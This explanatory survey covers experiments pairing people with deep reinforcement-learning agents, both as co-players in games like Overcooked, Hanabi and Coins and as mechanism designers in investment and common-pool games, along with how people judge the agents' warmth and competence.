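# Experiments that place people alongside deep reinforcement-learning partners and mechanism designers

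## What are these experiments, and how are they run?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It became well known through programs that beat strong human players at games such as Go and StarCraft. Between 2019 and 2025, several research groups, many of their members at the London laboratory DeepMind, placed such programs, usually called agents, among paid volunteers in small economic games. The agents served either as fellow players or as the authority that set the rules, and the researchers recorded how the people fared and what they thought of the experience.

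Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, ran an online investment game with 4,776 people. Participants in the UK or the USA accepted a short job on a crowdsourcing website and waited in an online lobby until the software found three other people. The four strangers then played 34 rounds, which took 20 to 30 minutes and paid each of them up to £8. In every round, each player received between 2 and 10 coins and privately decided how many to put into a shared "project". The software multiplied the coins in the project by 1.6 and paid them back to the group.

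For the first ten rounds everyone gets an equal share of the project. Then a "referee" decides the division for ten rounds, and a second referee does so for ten more. At least one of the two is a trained neural network. Nobody explains either referee's rule to the players, who have to work it out from what they receive. They then vote for the referee they would rather have again. Each referee's chance of running the last four paid rounds equals its share of the four votes, so no one gains by voting against their own preference. If a player runs out of time twice, a bot that chooses at random replaces them, and the researchers leave that game out of their analysis.

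### The dilemma inside the game

The opening rounds, with their equal split, are a version of the linear public goods game, which economists have used for decades to study collective action. Suppose each of the four players starts a round with 10 coins. Each coin contributed to the project becomes 1.6 coins, of which each player receives 0.4. The contributor loses 0.6 coins, and the other three players gain 1.2 between them. If player *i* contributes *c* coins and the whole group contributes *C*, player *i* ends the round with 10 − *c* + 0.4*C*.

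| Players who give all 10 coins | Project after multiplication | Each giver ends with | Each non-giver ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 64 | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 48 | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| One | 16 | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| None | 0 | – | 10 | 40 |

If all four players give their 10 coins, each takes home 16. If one free-rider keeps all 10 and still collects a share of what the others put in, the free-rider takes home 22 and the other three get 12 each. Whatever the others do, a player earns 6 more by keeping the coins than by giving them, but if all four keep their coins, each ends with 10 instead of 16. This is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. The dilemma exists because the multiplier is larger than 1, so giving increases the group's total, but smaller than the number of players, so the giver gets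 back less than they put in.

Unlike the four reasoners in the example, people usually give something at first and then give less. Koster and colleagues saw contributions decline over ten rounds of equal sharing, as many earlier laboratory studies had found. Under a different rule, the software could return to each player 1.6 times that player's own contribution. Every coin given would then earn a profit, so players would have no temptation to free-ride. But when endowments differ, a player who starts with 10 coins could earn far more under this rule than one who starts with 2. Because the rule for dividing the project's proceeds affects both how much people give and who ends up with the money, it is worth asking whether a learning program could find a good one.

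### How an agent learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. In these experiments, the input describes the current state of the game, such as what each player has just contributed. The output is an action or a set of probabilities over the available actions. This mapping from what the agent observes to what it does is called its policy. The researchers define a reward, a number they compute from events in the game, and train the network by changing its weights to increase the total reward over a game.

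An agent's network starts with random weights, so the agent behaves randomly at first. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained an agent whose network produced two outputs, a policy and a forecast of the reward still to come. In this method, the training program adjusts the weights to make an action more probable in similar situations if it leads to more reward than forecast, and less probable if it leads to less. Over millions of rounds, these small adjustments add up to a strategy without anyone showing the agent a good move.

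The agent becomes good at whatever it is rewarded for, so the choice of reward is the researchers' most consequential decision. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the reward was the total money that all players took home over the whole game. The agent received no reward for equality or for the players' good opinion.

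An agent that will play alongside others needs partners to practise with, and the easiest partners to supply are copies of itself, an approach called self-play. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, trained agents this way for 50 million steps in Coins, a two-player game of collecting coloured coins, before any of them met a person. Self-play requires no human data, but an agent may adapt to the habits of its copies and then meet partners with different habits. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, give the example of self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but have struggled with assertive human drivers, even those who only inch forward at a junction.

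### Partner or rule-setter

The agents in Coins are co-players, which move under the same rules as the human participant and have their own scores. The referee in the investment game instead sets the rule that turns other players' choices into payouts. It receives no endowment and contributes nothing. Economists call the party in this position the principal or the social planner. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) call the rule itself the "mechanism", which makes the agent a mechanism designer. Its reward depends on what happens to the people under the rule, such as how they vote or how much they earn.

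The mechanism designers in these studies differ considerably in how much power they have. The referee's division of the project is final. In the 2025 game of Koster and colleagues, the agent decides how much each of four players receives from a common pool, and can give a player nothing. The players decide how much to pay back, and whatever they return grows by 40 per cent. In the network game of McKee and colleagues, the agent can only advise. Sixteen people are connected in a network, where cooperating costs a player 0.05 for each neighbour and gives each neighbour 0.10. After every round, the agent recommends links to make or break, and the people concerned may refuse.

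In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues made much the same distinction between an "individual perspective", which concerns how one party can reach its goals among others, and a "planner perspective", which concerns the welfare of a whole population. In training, copies of a co-player can fill every seat in its game, but a mechanism designer must be trained with separate players because their task differs from its own.

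### From recorded play to a test on people

Most of the mechanism-design studies solve this problem by building artificial participants from recorded human play. Koster and colleagues' version for the investment game has five steps.

1. The researchers record people playing under simple, hand-written mechanisms. Their pilot work yielded about 4,000 individual records.
2. They train virtual players, which are neural networks that imitate those people. After each round the network receives everyone's endowment, contribution and payout, and outputs a probability for each contribution the player might make next, from 0 to 10 coins. Training raises the probability of whatever the recorded person did. The team checked the result against the play of 384 people whose records it had kept out of training.
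3. They train the agent on the virtual players. This took 10,000 updates of the weights with 1,024 simulated games behind each, or a little over 10 million games.
4. They freeze the weights, so that every human group faces exactly the same policy.
5. They test the frozen agent on new people, next to baseline mechanisms for comparison.

The team could then add the new records to the old ones and start again from the second step. The first virtual players imitate people who played under other mechanisms, and people may react differently to a rule that none of them has experienced. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as a general paradox of the method, since one needs a good model of people to train the mechanism but needs the mechanism to train that model.

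Not every study follows all five steps. Researchers who train a co-player through self-play can skip the first two. In the network game, McKee and colleagues used bots instead of neural networks that imitate people. Each bot made its choices using a short formula whose parameters the team had fitted to human data.

Training the agent with real participants from the start would take too many sessions and too much money, although it would be simpler. McKee and colleagues trained their agent for up to 50 million simulated rounds. A session with people covered 15 rounds, lasted 26.5 minutes on average and paid each of 16 participants about $11.79. At those rates, 50 million rounds would take about 3.3 million sessions and $630 million in payments for one training run, and the team made 30. Their whole study, with 87 human groups, produced about 1,300 rounds. A learning method that needed less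 experience would lower the cost, but it would have to need tens of thousands of times less. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss a second difficulty with live training, which is that people adjust to the mechanism while the mechanism adjusts to them. If both change at a similar speed, the agent is always fitting its policy to people's earlier behavior.

### What the researchers measure

The simplest measurement is score, the points or money that a participant earns. When the agent is a co-player, the score indicates whether it was a useful partner. The score does not measure whether the participant enjoyed the partnership, and McKee and colleagues point out that people may strongly prefer one of two agents that bring them similar scores.

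The natural way to evaluate a mechanism designer is to measure outcomes for the group: the players' total earnings, how many of them cooperated, how long a shared resource lasted, and how evenly the money was distributed. The usual measure of evenness is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one player has everything. These measures need to be read together because a low Gini coefficient can accompany a bad outcome. In the common-pool game of Koster and colleagues, the coefficient was lowest after the pool had collapsed, because by then nobody was getting anything.

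Researchers use ratings to measure impressions that payoffs don't record. Participants mark on five-point scales how warm or competent a partner seemed, or whether they agree that the manager of the pool had a fair policy. They may also say which of two partners they liked better, which is a stated preference. These questions are easy to ask, but people may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

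Choices with consequences are a partial remedy. A participant may have to decide whether to play another paid round with the same agent or alone, whether to accept a recommended link, or which referee to vote for. These choices are revealed preferences, and participants have a reason to choose sincerely because they must live with the result. The choices are also coarse measures, since a vote between two referees shows which one the voter preferred, but not why or whether both were poor.

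### Where the experiments came from

Much of the earlier research on learning agents was shaped by games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the multi-agent papers that different fields cite. They found that 10 to 15 per cent of such citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning were to work on conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics, though they acknowledge that this is a rough proxy.

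Earlier experiments had put people and machines together in games where their interests partly conflicted. In 2018, *Cooperating with machines* presented an algorithm that combined reinforcement learning with signalling, and that cooperated with people in repeated two-player games about as well as people cooperate with each other. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, worked at a larger scale, with 1,024 people in 64 networks, and wrote their bots' rules by hand. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent to 79.4 per cent over the game.

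*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, published in December 2020 by eight researchers, most of them at DeepMind, turned this scattered interest into an agenda. It called for AI research on how people and machines can improve their joint welfare, especially where interests partly conflict and trust and commitment become difficult. Dafoe and colleagues wrote that researchers studying groups that mix people and machines would have to borrow from social psychology, sociology and behavioural economics. Kevin McKee, one of the eight, later led both the Coins study and the network study.

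Many studies still use only simulated players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner to allocate resources across a network of them. The players change strategy by the Fermi rule, a formula from evolutionary game theory in which a player is more likely to copy another player who earns more. Such a study can run as many games as the computer allows, and in this one the researchers were able to distil the planner's policy into readable rules. But they also chose in advance the formula that determines every reaction to the planner, so the simulation cannot show whether real people would resent an allocation and stop contributing.

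Tacchetti and colleagues make the point with the AI Economist, an agent that learned to set taxes for simulated workers. They think voters would be unlikely to accept its plan, which had marginal rates above 50 per cent at every income level and up to 80 per cent for people on lower incomes. The simulated workers could respond to a tax by changing how they worked and traded, and some learned to shift income from one tax year to the next. But the model could not measure whether a population would tolerate the schedule.

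## Do agents trained in simulation play well with people?

Most studies that test whether trained agents play well with people use common-payoff games, in which every player gets the same reward. This rules out selfishness, which can make a group do badly in the investment game, so if two capable players still do badly together, they have failed to coordinate. Many of these studies use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked.

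*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version. Two cooks share a small kitchen drawn as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. The difficulty is working around the other cook, since the recipe is easy.

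### Why copies are misleading partners

One of the kitchens, Coordination Ring, is a narrow loop around a central counter. The cooks have to travel between opposite corners and cannot pass each other. They make soup equally fast whether both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but if they go in different directions, they meet and stop.

Suppose an agent learns to cook in this kitchen through self-play, with a copy of itself as its partner. Its random starting weights give it a slight lean towards, say, clockwise, and its copy has the same lean. Games in which both go clockwise produce a little more soup, so training strengthens the habit until both cooks always go that way. The agent then never meets a partner coming in the other direction, so it gets no reward for learning how to respond to one. If it is later paired with a person who is equally likely to go either way, its first move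 will suit that person half of the time. The training score doesn't reveal this problem, because the agent's first move always suits its copy.

Different training runs produce different habits. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared eight separately trained agents in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Each agent stood in the bottom left corner of the ring, holding an onion. Some preferred to move up, which starts a clockwise lap, and others preferred to move right, which starts an anticlockwise one.

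Self-play works better in competitive games such as chess or Go than in cooperative ones, because an opponent's unexpected move is usually a mistake that helps the agent. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent prepares for the worst and expects 3 points, but receives 7 when the person errs. In the shared-payoff game, it chooses the branch that leads to 8 points if the partner plays perfectly, but the partner errs and both get 1.

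### Capture the Flag

An early test of learned agents as human teammates used a game that mixes cooperation with competition. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Like human players, the agents saw the game through a first-person view on a screen. Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games on randomly generated maps, with changing teammates and opponents.

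The tournament that followed randomly matched 40 human players and the agents as teammates and opponents (DeepMind, 2019). On maps new to everyone, pairs of people captured on average 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. A human player beat a pair of agents only with an agent as teammate, and even then the estimated chance of winning was 5 per cent. In a separate test, after twelve hours of practice against one fixed pair of agents, two professional games testers who could talk to each other won 25 per cent of games and drew 6.3 per cent.

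DeepMind also surveyed the participants, who rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. This is encouraging but weak evidence of coordination. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out, a strong player can win games for a team while paying little attention to its partner, and participants may have given some of the credit for winning to teamwork. The agents' tags were accurate 80 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for people, and they reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, against 559 for people. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than people, so aim was only part of their advantage. To separate teamwork from individual skill, researchers would have to compare a person's results with an agent and with a human teammate of equal individual skill.

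### Training against a model of human play

Overcooked leaves less room for this ambiguity because it has no opponents to outshoot, and a cook who ignores their partner soon bumps into them. Carroll and colleagues used the game to compare agents trained only with other agents to one trained with a virtual player like those built for the investment game.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the recordings to train the virtual player that would be the agent's partner, and the other half to train a second virtual player for testing. Both were crude imitations that sometimes walked into an obstacle repeatedly, so the researchers added a rule that made them act at random when they got stuck. The agent began with self-play and gradually moved to practising with the first virtual player. That player's weights stayed fixed, so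 only the agent adapted.

The self-play agents scored far lower with the second virtual player than with copies of themselves. So did agents from population-based training, in which a pool of agents practise together and the software replaces the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The agent that had practised with a virtual player did much better than either group.

The team then recruited 60 users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paired each with one of the three agents in all five kitchens. The agent trained on human play scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it outperformed the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and population-based training (p < 0.01), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good. In some kitchens,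 a person paired with this agent also scored higher than two people playing together.

The researchers watched the games to look for an explanation, and they call their observations speculative. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents kept colliding with people until the person gave way. The agent trained on human play kept its direction when it was fetching soup and otherwise tended to adopt the person's. In another kitchen, which has two pots, the self-play agent used only one. It would wait for the person to empty that pot while the person was busy filling the other.

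Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Because an imitation of a person is erratic, the agent trained with it may have benefited from seeing a wider range of situations, whether or not these resembled human play. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should also have provided variety and had not helped. But they conceded that enough variety might recover most of the lost performance, and they proposed testing this by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens. Much of the later research can be read as a test of this explanation.

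### Fictitious Co-Play

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with a variety of partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, uses no recordings of people and has four steps.

1. Train 32 agents by self-play, separately and from different random starting weights. Because they never meet, some can settle on clockwise and others on anticlockwise.
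2. Keep old versions of each agent. The software saves a copy, called a checkpoint, every 10 million steps of a run of one billion. The researchers keep three: the untrained network, the copy that earned closest to half of the final reward, and the finished agent. This makes 96 partners, from beginners to experts, with no extra training.
3. Freeze the weights of all 96, so that no partner can adapt.
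4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from this pool.

If S(*a*, *b*) is agent *a*'s expected score with partner *b*, self-play trains an agent to maximise S(*a*, *a*). Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to maximise the average of S(*a*, *b*) over the whole pool of partners, which makes it a "best response" to the pool. A fixed habit scores poorly because it suits only some of the partners. The network has a memory of the game so far, so it can detect what kind of partner it has and adapt.

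The early checkpoints were essential. With a virtual player as partner, agents trained with the full method delivered an average of 10.6 soups in a 540-step game, while agents trained only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, which are close to useless, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that has worked only with experts has not practised doing most of the work itself or getting past a cook who is standing in the way. Strouse and colleagues analysed the recordings and found that people stand still surprisingly often in this game.

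For the human test, 114 people in the United States each played 20 one-minute games, four in each of five kitchens, with different kinds of agent in random order. They received ten cents for every soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 3.4 soups per game across all partners. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a virtual player, as in Carroll and colleagues' work (p < 0.001 for each comparison). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

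The result on scores is strong, since every participant met every kind of agent and the differences were large compared with the variation between games. The preference is less secure. Against the agent trained on human play, its p-value was 0.047, which would not meet the threshold of 0.0125 set by a common correction for four comparisons (0.05 divided by four). That agent's training also drew on little human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half of the data to train the virtual player the agent practised with, whereas Carroll and colleagues had used half of about 16. The newer virtual players performed better than the earlier ones in three kitchens and worse in two. The study therefore shows that a varied pool of simulated partners can be worth more than a small amount of human data, but not what a larger amount would have achieved.

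People delivered about the same number of soups with two of the losing agents, the one trained on human play and the one from the jointly trained population, but they clearly preferred the one trained on human play (p = 0.003).

The two approaches can also be combined, as Strouse and colleagues suggested. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trained a generative model on the play of simulated partners, adjusted it with a small amount of human data, and used it to generate new practice partners. This study also ended with real people playing with the agents and answering a questionnaire about them.

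### Hanabi and the appeal of rule-based partners

Hanabi is a cooperative card game that depends almost entirely on conventions. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Partners do well if they agree on what a hint implies beyond its literal content. Agents that practise together can invent their own codes. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was safe to play. A person would be unlikely to guess this code.

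Agents that rely on such codes can fail almost completely with partners who don't know them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI research, paired learning agents from independent training runs, and they scored just above zero out of 25 points. A partner with the wrong habits slows the kitchen down in Overcooked, but in Hanabi a misread hint can lead a player to play the wrong card, and a few such errors end the game.

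Rule-based agents avoid the problem because their programmers give them conventions that people already use. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that learned agents were by then slightly outperforming rule-based agents, but people still considered the rule-based agents better teammates. It also reports that the best average score a rule-based agent had reached with people was 15 points, while pairs of people on the website Hanab.live averaged 17.

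The difference between 15 and 17 shouldn't be given much weight, because the figures come from different groups of players, and those who use a website devoted to Hanabi have probably practised. *The Hanabi Challenge* also warns that people online often abandon a game once a perfect score is impossible, which distorts any average based on such games. The rule-based agents differ from the learned ones both in how researchers made them and in whether they follow human conventions, so people may have preferred them only for their familiar conventions. If so, people should like a learned agent that follows the same conventions just as much.

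The design of a more recent experiment could help with this. For *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 participants each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. The rule-based agent was modelled on human play, and the learned agent had learned the game by playing with it, so their conventions are closer than those of a rule-based agent and an agent trained by self-play would be. Every participant played with all three kinds of partner, so the comparison does not depend on who was assigned to which. The researchers used participants' answers, with data from two other studies, to develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems.

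### Varying the kitchen

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed in 2019. "Zero-shot coordination" means cooperating with an unfamiliar partner without practice. The team trained a single agent by self-play, the method that had done badly with people, but changed the kitchen from game to game. Their software can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens in which soup can be made.

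In the earlier notation, this method maximises the average of S(*a*, *a*) over many kitchens. The agent still meets only itself, but Jha and colleagues argue that changing the kitchen helps it work with new partners by discouraging memorisation. An agent trained in one kitchen can memorise a sequence, such as going to the third cell from the left and pressing a key. When the kitchen keeps changing, memorised sequences stop working, and the agent needs more general behaviour, such as keeping out of the other cook's way.

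In the first tests with simulated partners, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens. The 2021 study could not have found this limit, because its agents played only in kitchens they had trained in. Agents trained by E3T (Efficient End-to-End Training) also scored zero in the new kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that makes the practice partner partly random and trains the agent to predict what the partner will do. The agent trained across kitchens could still cook in the new kitchens.

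Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, 40 for each of the two hardest standard kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Each participant played with all the agents and rated each one on seven questions. The main competitors had trained in the test kitchen, while the cross-environment agent had never trained there, although a second version of it received some extra practice in that kitchen.

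The cross-environment agent earned more with people than Fictitious Co-Play did (p < 0.001), even without the additional practice, but it earned less than E3T. On the questionnaire, participants rated the cross-environment agents above all the others, and for the version with additional practice the difference from E3T was statistically significant (p < 0.01). They described these agents as more adaptable and less frustrating, which is consistent with the cross-environment agent colliding with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its flexibility can lower earnings, because an agent that goes along with a participant's poor plan will make less soup than one that sticks to an efficient routine.

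Participants liked the cross-environment agent best even though it was trained without human data, which weakens the idea that people like agents because they play like people. They may have found it easy to work with, as people did the rule-based Hanabi players. However, participants only stated their preferences and did not have to act on them, unlike those in the Coins study by McKee and colleagues.

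Training in varied kitchens does not entirely eliminate private conventions. Zhang and colleagues tested the method in a simpler game, in which two agents earn a reward if they both go to the same one of two goals. The cross-environment agent did well when the goals moved, but its score fell when it had an unfamiliar partner. When both the goals and the partner changed, it earned about half as much as the agent that Zhang and colleagues had trained.

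Zhang and colleagues' agent combines the two kinds of variety. They train a set of partners by self-play across many kitchens, keep early, middle and late checkpoints as in Fictitious Co-Play, and then train a new agent with these partners across many kitchens. The new agent therefore maximises the average of S(*a*, *b*) over both partners and kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried this combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues also trained the network to predict, at every step, what the kitchen would look like one step later. Part of what changes is the partner's position, so the network can only predict well if it keeps track of what the partner is likely to do.

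There are signs that the agent adapts to its partner's skill. The researchers could estimate from the network's internal activity whether a simulated partner was at an early, middle or late stage of training, and the estimate improved during the game. The agent also changed its behaviour. When one pot contains two onions and a nearer pot contains one, the agent drops its onion into the nearer pot if its partner is well trained, since the partner will probably bring another, but walks to the fuller pot and completes that soup itself if its partner is poorly trained. With human partners, this estimate of skill corresponded only loosely to their reported experience with Overcooked.

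In the human test, 73 participants each played one short game with each of six kinds of agent, again in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with any other. Participants rated it the most adaptable and said it frustrated them less and got in their way less. Zhang and colleagues describe this as state-of-the-art performance under their protocol, but the six agents did not include E3T, which had earned the highest scores with people a year earlier.

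The Capture the Flag agents of 2018 had already trained with varied partners on varied maps, but in that game skill could hide poor coordination. The recent experiments use a game where poor coordination is harder to hide, and they offer a way to separate the effects of the two kinds of variety. Their results support, at least in part, the alternative explanation, which Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, that enough variety can make up for the absence of human data. It is still unclear whether adding human data would help, because neither Jha and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues included an agent trained on human play in their tests with people.

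These experiments still cover a narrow range of situations. The agents in both studies learned the game from scratch by reinforcement learning, without language models, and could not talk to their partners. The games with people lasted 200 time steps, shorter than the one-minute games of 2021, so participants had little time to get used to an agent or tire of it. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) gave its 40 participants a somewhat richer task by including a kitchen where the cooks can prepare two different dishes, which gives them more plans to agree or disagree about.

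### Did the simulated partners pick the right agents?

Researchers usually test an agent with simulated partners before they test it with people. Readers can compare the two kinds of test in four of the Overcooked studies.

| Study | Simulated test partners | Result with simulated partners | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Virtual player | Agent trained on human play far ahead of self-play | Ahead in three kitchens, about level in two |
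| Strouse and colleagues | Virtual player, self-play agents, untrained agents | Fictitious Co-Play first | Fictitious Co-Play first |
| Jha and colleagues | Separately trained agents of the same kind | Cross-environment agent ahead of E3T | E3T ahead of cross-environment agent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Separately trained agents of the same kind, virtual player | Combined method first | Combined method first |

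In three of four cases, the agent that did best with simulated partners also did best with people. In the fourth, the cross-environment agent did nearly as well as E3T with people. That reversal may partly reflect the choice of kitchens, because the averages with simulated partners covered five kitchens and people played in only two. These results suggest that tests with simulated partners can detect large differences between agents but are unreliable for small ones.

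Simulated tests were less accurate about the size of the differences. In 2019 the advantage of training on human play was smaller with people than with the virtual player. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people learned during the game how an inflexible agent behaved and worked around it. In one cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always left the pot by the same route, even if someone was standing there, and people learned to stay clear. The virtual player could not learn this way, so it made the self-play agent look like a worse partner than it was with people.

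Virtual players can also miss some of the ways people play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared virtual players with the 2019 human recordings in three kitchens, measuring each player's share of the soups delivered and of the onions put in the pot. Some divisions of labour seen among people never appeared among the virtual players, and the paper concludes that tests with virtual players cannot give a full comparison of methods. One likely reason is the amount of data. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still used the 2019 recordings, and the virtual players in their tests had learned from three to five games per kitchen.

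Testing agents with separately trained partners requires no recordings of people, but it can overstate how well a training method works. If every training run of a method produces the clockwise habit, the agents will cooperate perfectly with each other and still collide with people. Jha and colleagues recognised this and also paired agents from different methods, and the cross-environment agents again did well. These pairings still did not predict that E3T would score higher with people.

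Simulated tests can also determine which agents people play with. Strouse and colleagues used them to choose candidates for their human study. An agent that plays well with people but not with simulated partners could therefore be excluded before anyone plays with it, and comparing the remaining agents in human play would not reveal the mistake.

These simulated partners have no opinions of their teammates, so their scores could not have shown that people would prefer one of two equally productive agents. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) tests whether researchers can predict such preferences in another way. Publicly available Hanabi agents first played with each other in every pairing. The researchers used these games to calculate a set of measures for each agent, then selected some of the agents to play with people. The selection ranged from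 an agent that makes random legal moves to SmartBot, a rule-based agent that uses common human conventions. It also included a learned agent that relies almost entirely on the information in the game and assumes almost nothing about how its partner behaves.

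## How do people judge an artificial partner's warmth and competence, and do they act on it?

People may prefer one of two equally productive partners, and to explain why, social psychologists would look first at the impression each partner makes. Research finds that people quickly judge a stranger's warmth, which is how well-intentioned the stranger seems, and competence, which is how able the stranger seems to carry out those intentions. A kind neighbour who cannot fix a tap is high in warmth and low in competence, and a skilled burglar is the reverse.

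Susan Fiske, a psychologist at Princeton, helped develop the Stereotype Content Model, the best-known theory of how people judge warmth and competence. According to the model, people see others as warm when their interests align and as cold when their interests conflict, and tend to see high-status people as competent. Psychologists have found the same two dimensions in impressions of animals, consumer brands and robots.

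McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, asked whether people also judge software by its warmth and competence. They ran nine studies with 3,300 people. In one, 30 participants attributed more intentions and goals to systems such as virtual assistants than to everyday tools with similar uses. In another, participants felt no more grateful to the systems than to the tools, but said they would be more polite to the systems. The researchers then asked 99 people to write a few sentences about systems such as Siri, AlphaGo and self-driving cars, and used a dictionary program to sort the words. About 9 per cent of what people wrote concerned warmth and 11 per cent competence. These percentages measure what people think about when describing a system, not whether they approve of it, since both "friendly" and "impersonal and cold" concern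 warmth.

Later studies in the series found that people see a system as warmer if its interests align with human interests, and as more competent if it operates without human direction. In the last study, participants' ratings of warmth and competence predicted whether they would cooperate with a deep-learning system in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. Players in this game can be kind or unkind, but they have little opportunity to show how competent they are. To study both judgments together, the researchers needed a game in which a partner could have good or bad intentions and carry them out well or badly.

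### Coins

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* used a game called Coins. Two players of different colours, say red and blue, move around a small room in which red and blue coins appear at random. A player collects a coin by stepping on it and gains 1 point, whatever the coin's colour. If the coin matches the other player's colour, that other player loses 2 points.

In the games with people, the room measured 11 cells by 11 and a game lasted 300 steps, or one minute. At each step a coin had a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing in any given cell, or about 18 coins per game. The table below rounds this up to 20, ten of each colour. Its figures hold if the players collect every coin and each gets half the coins of a colour that both want. The last column uses a second set of payoffs, explained later.

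| Participant collects | Partner collects | Participant's points | Partner's points | Participant's points, second payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own colour only | Own colour only | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Own colour only | Both colours | −5 | 15 | 35 |
| Both colours | Own colour only | 15 | −5 | 55 |
| Both colours | Both colours | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Whatever the partner does, the participant earns 5 more points by taking coins of both colours. But if both players do this, each ends up with 0 points instead of 10. Coins is therefore a social dilemma with the same order of payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, but players make their choices coin by coin as they move around, and can do so quickly or slowly.

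### Four agents from two settings

McKee and colleagues wanted partners that people would perceive differently, so they varied two settings that were meant to affect warmth and competence separately.

The setting for warmth was social value orientation, an idea from psychology about how much weight a person gives to their own outcomes and to other people's. In the agents it is an angle, θ, which changes the reward during training:

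U = *r*(self) × cos θ + *r*(other) × sin θ

Here *r*(self) and *r*(other) are the points the agent and its partner have just received. At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the agent learns only from its own points. At 45 degrees both are about 0.71, so the agent learns equally from its own points and its partner's. When an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour, it gains 1 point and its partner loses 2. The selfish agent (0 degrees) receives a reward of 1 for this, while the prosocial agent (45 degrees) receives 0.71 × (1 − 2), or −0.71. A coin of its own colour gives the prosocial agent +0.71. Training with this reward teaches the prosocial agent to leave its partner's coins alone, although nobody programmed it to do so.

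During self-play, the selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave any, so their combined score stayed around zero, as in the last row of the table. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the wrong ones, and their combined score rose well above the selfish agents'.

The researchers varied competence with a "trembling hand", a game theory term for a player intending one move but accidentally making another. Half of the time, the software replaced a trembling agent's chosen action with a random one. It did this only after training, so a trembling agent had the same policy as its steady counterpart but carried it out badly. Combining the two settings gave four agents: steady selfish, trembling selfish, steady prosocial and trembling prosocial.

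The settings do not completely separate intention from skill. A trembling prosocial agent sometimes steps on the person's coins by accident, and a trembling selfish agent takes fewer coins than it otherwise would. The tremor therefore changes both how skilled the agent looks and how well it treats the person, which matters for the study's most surprising result.

### What people thought of the agents

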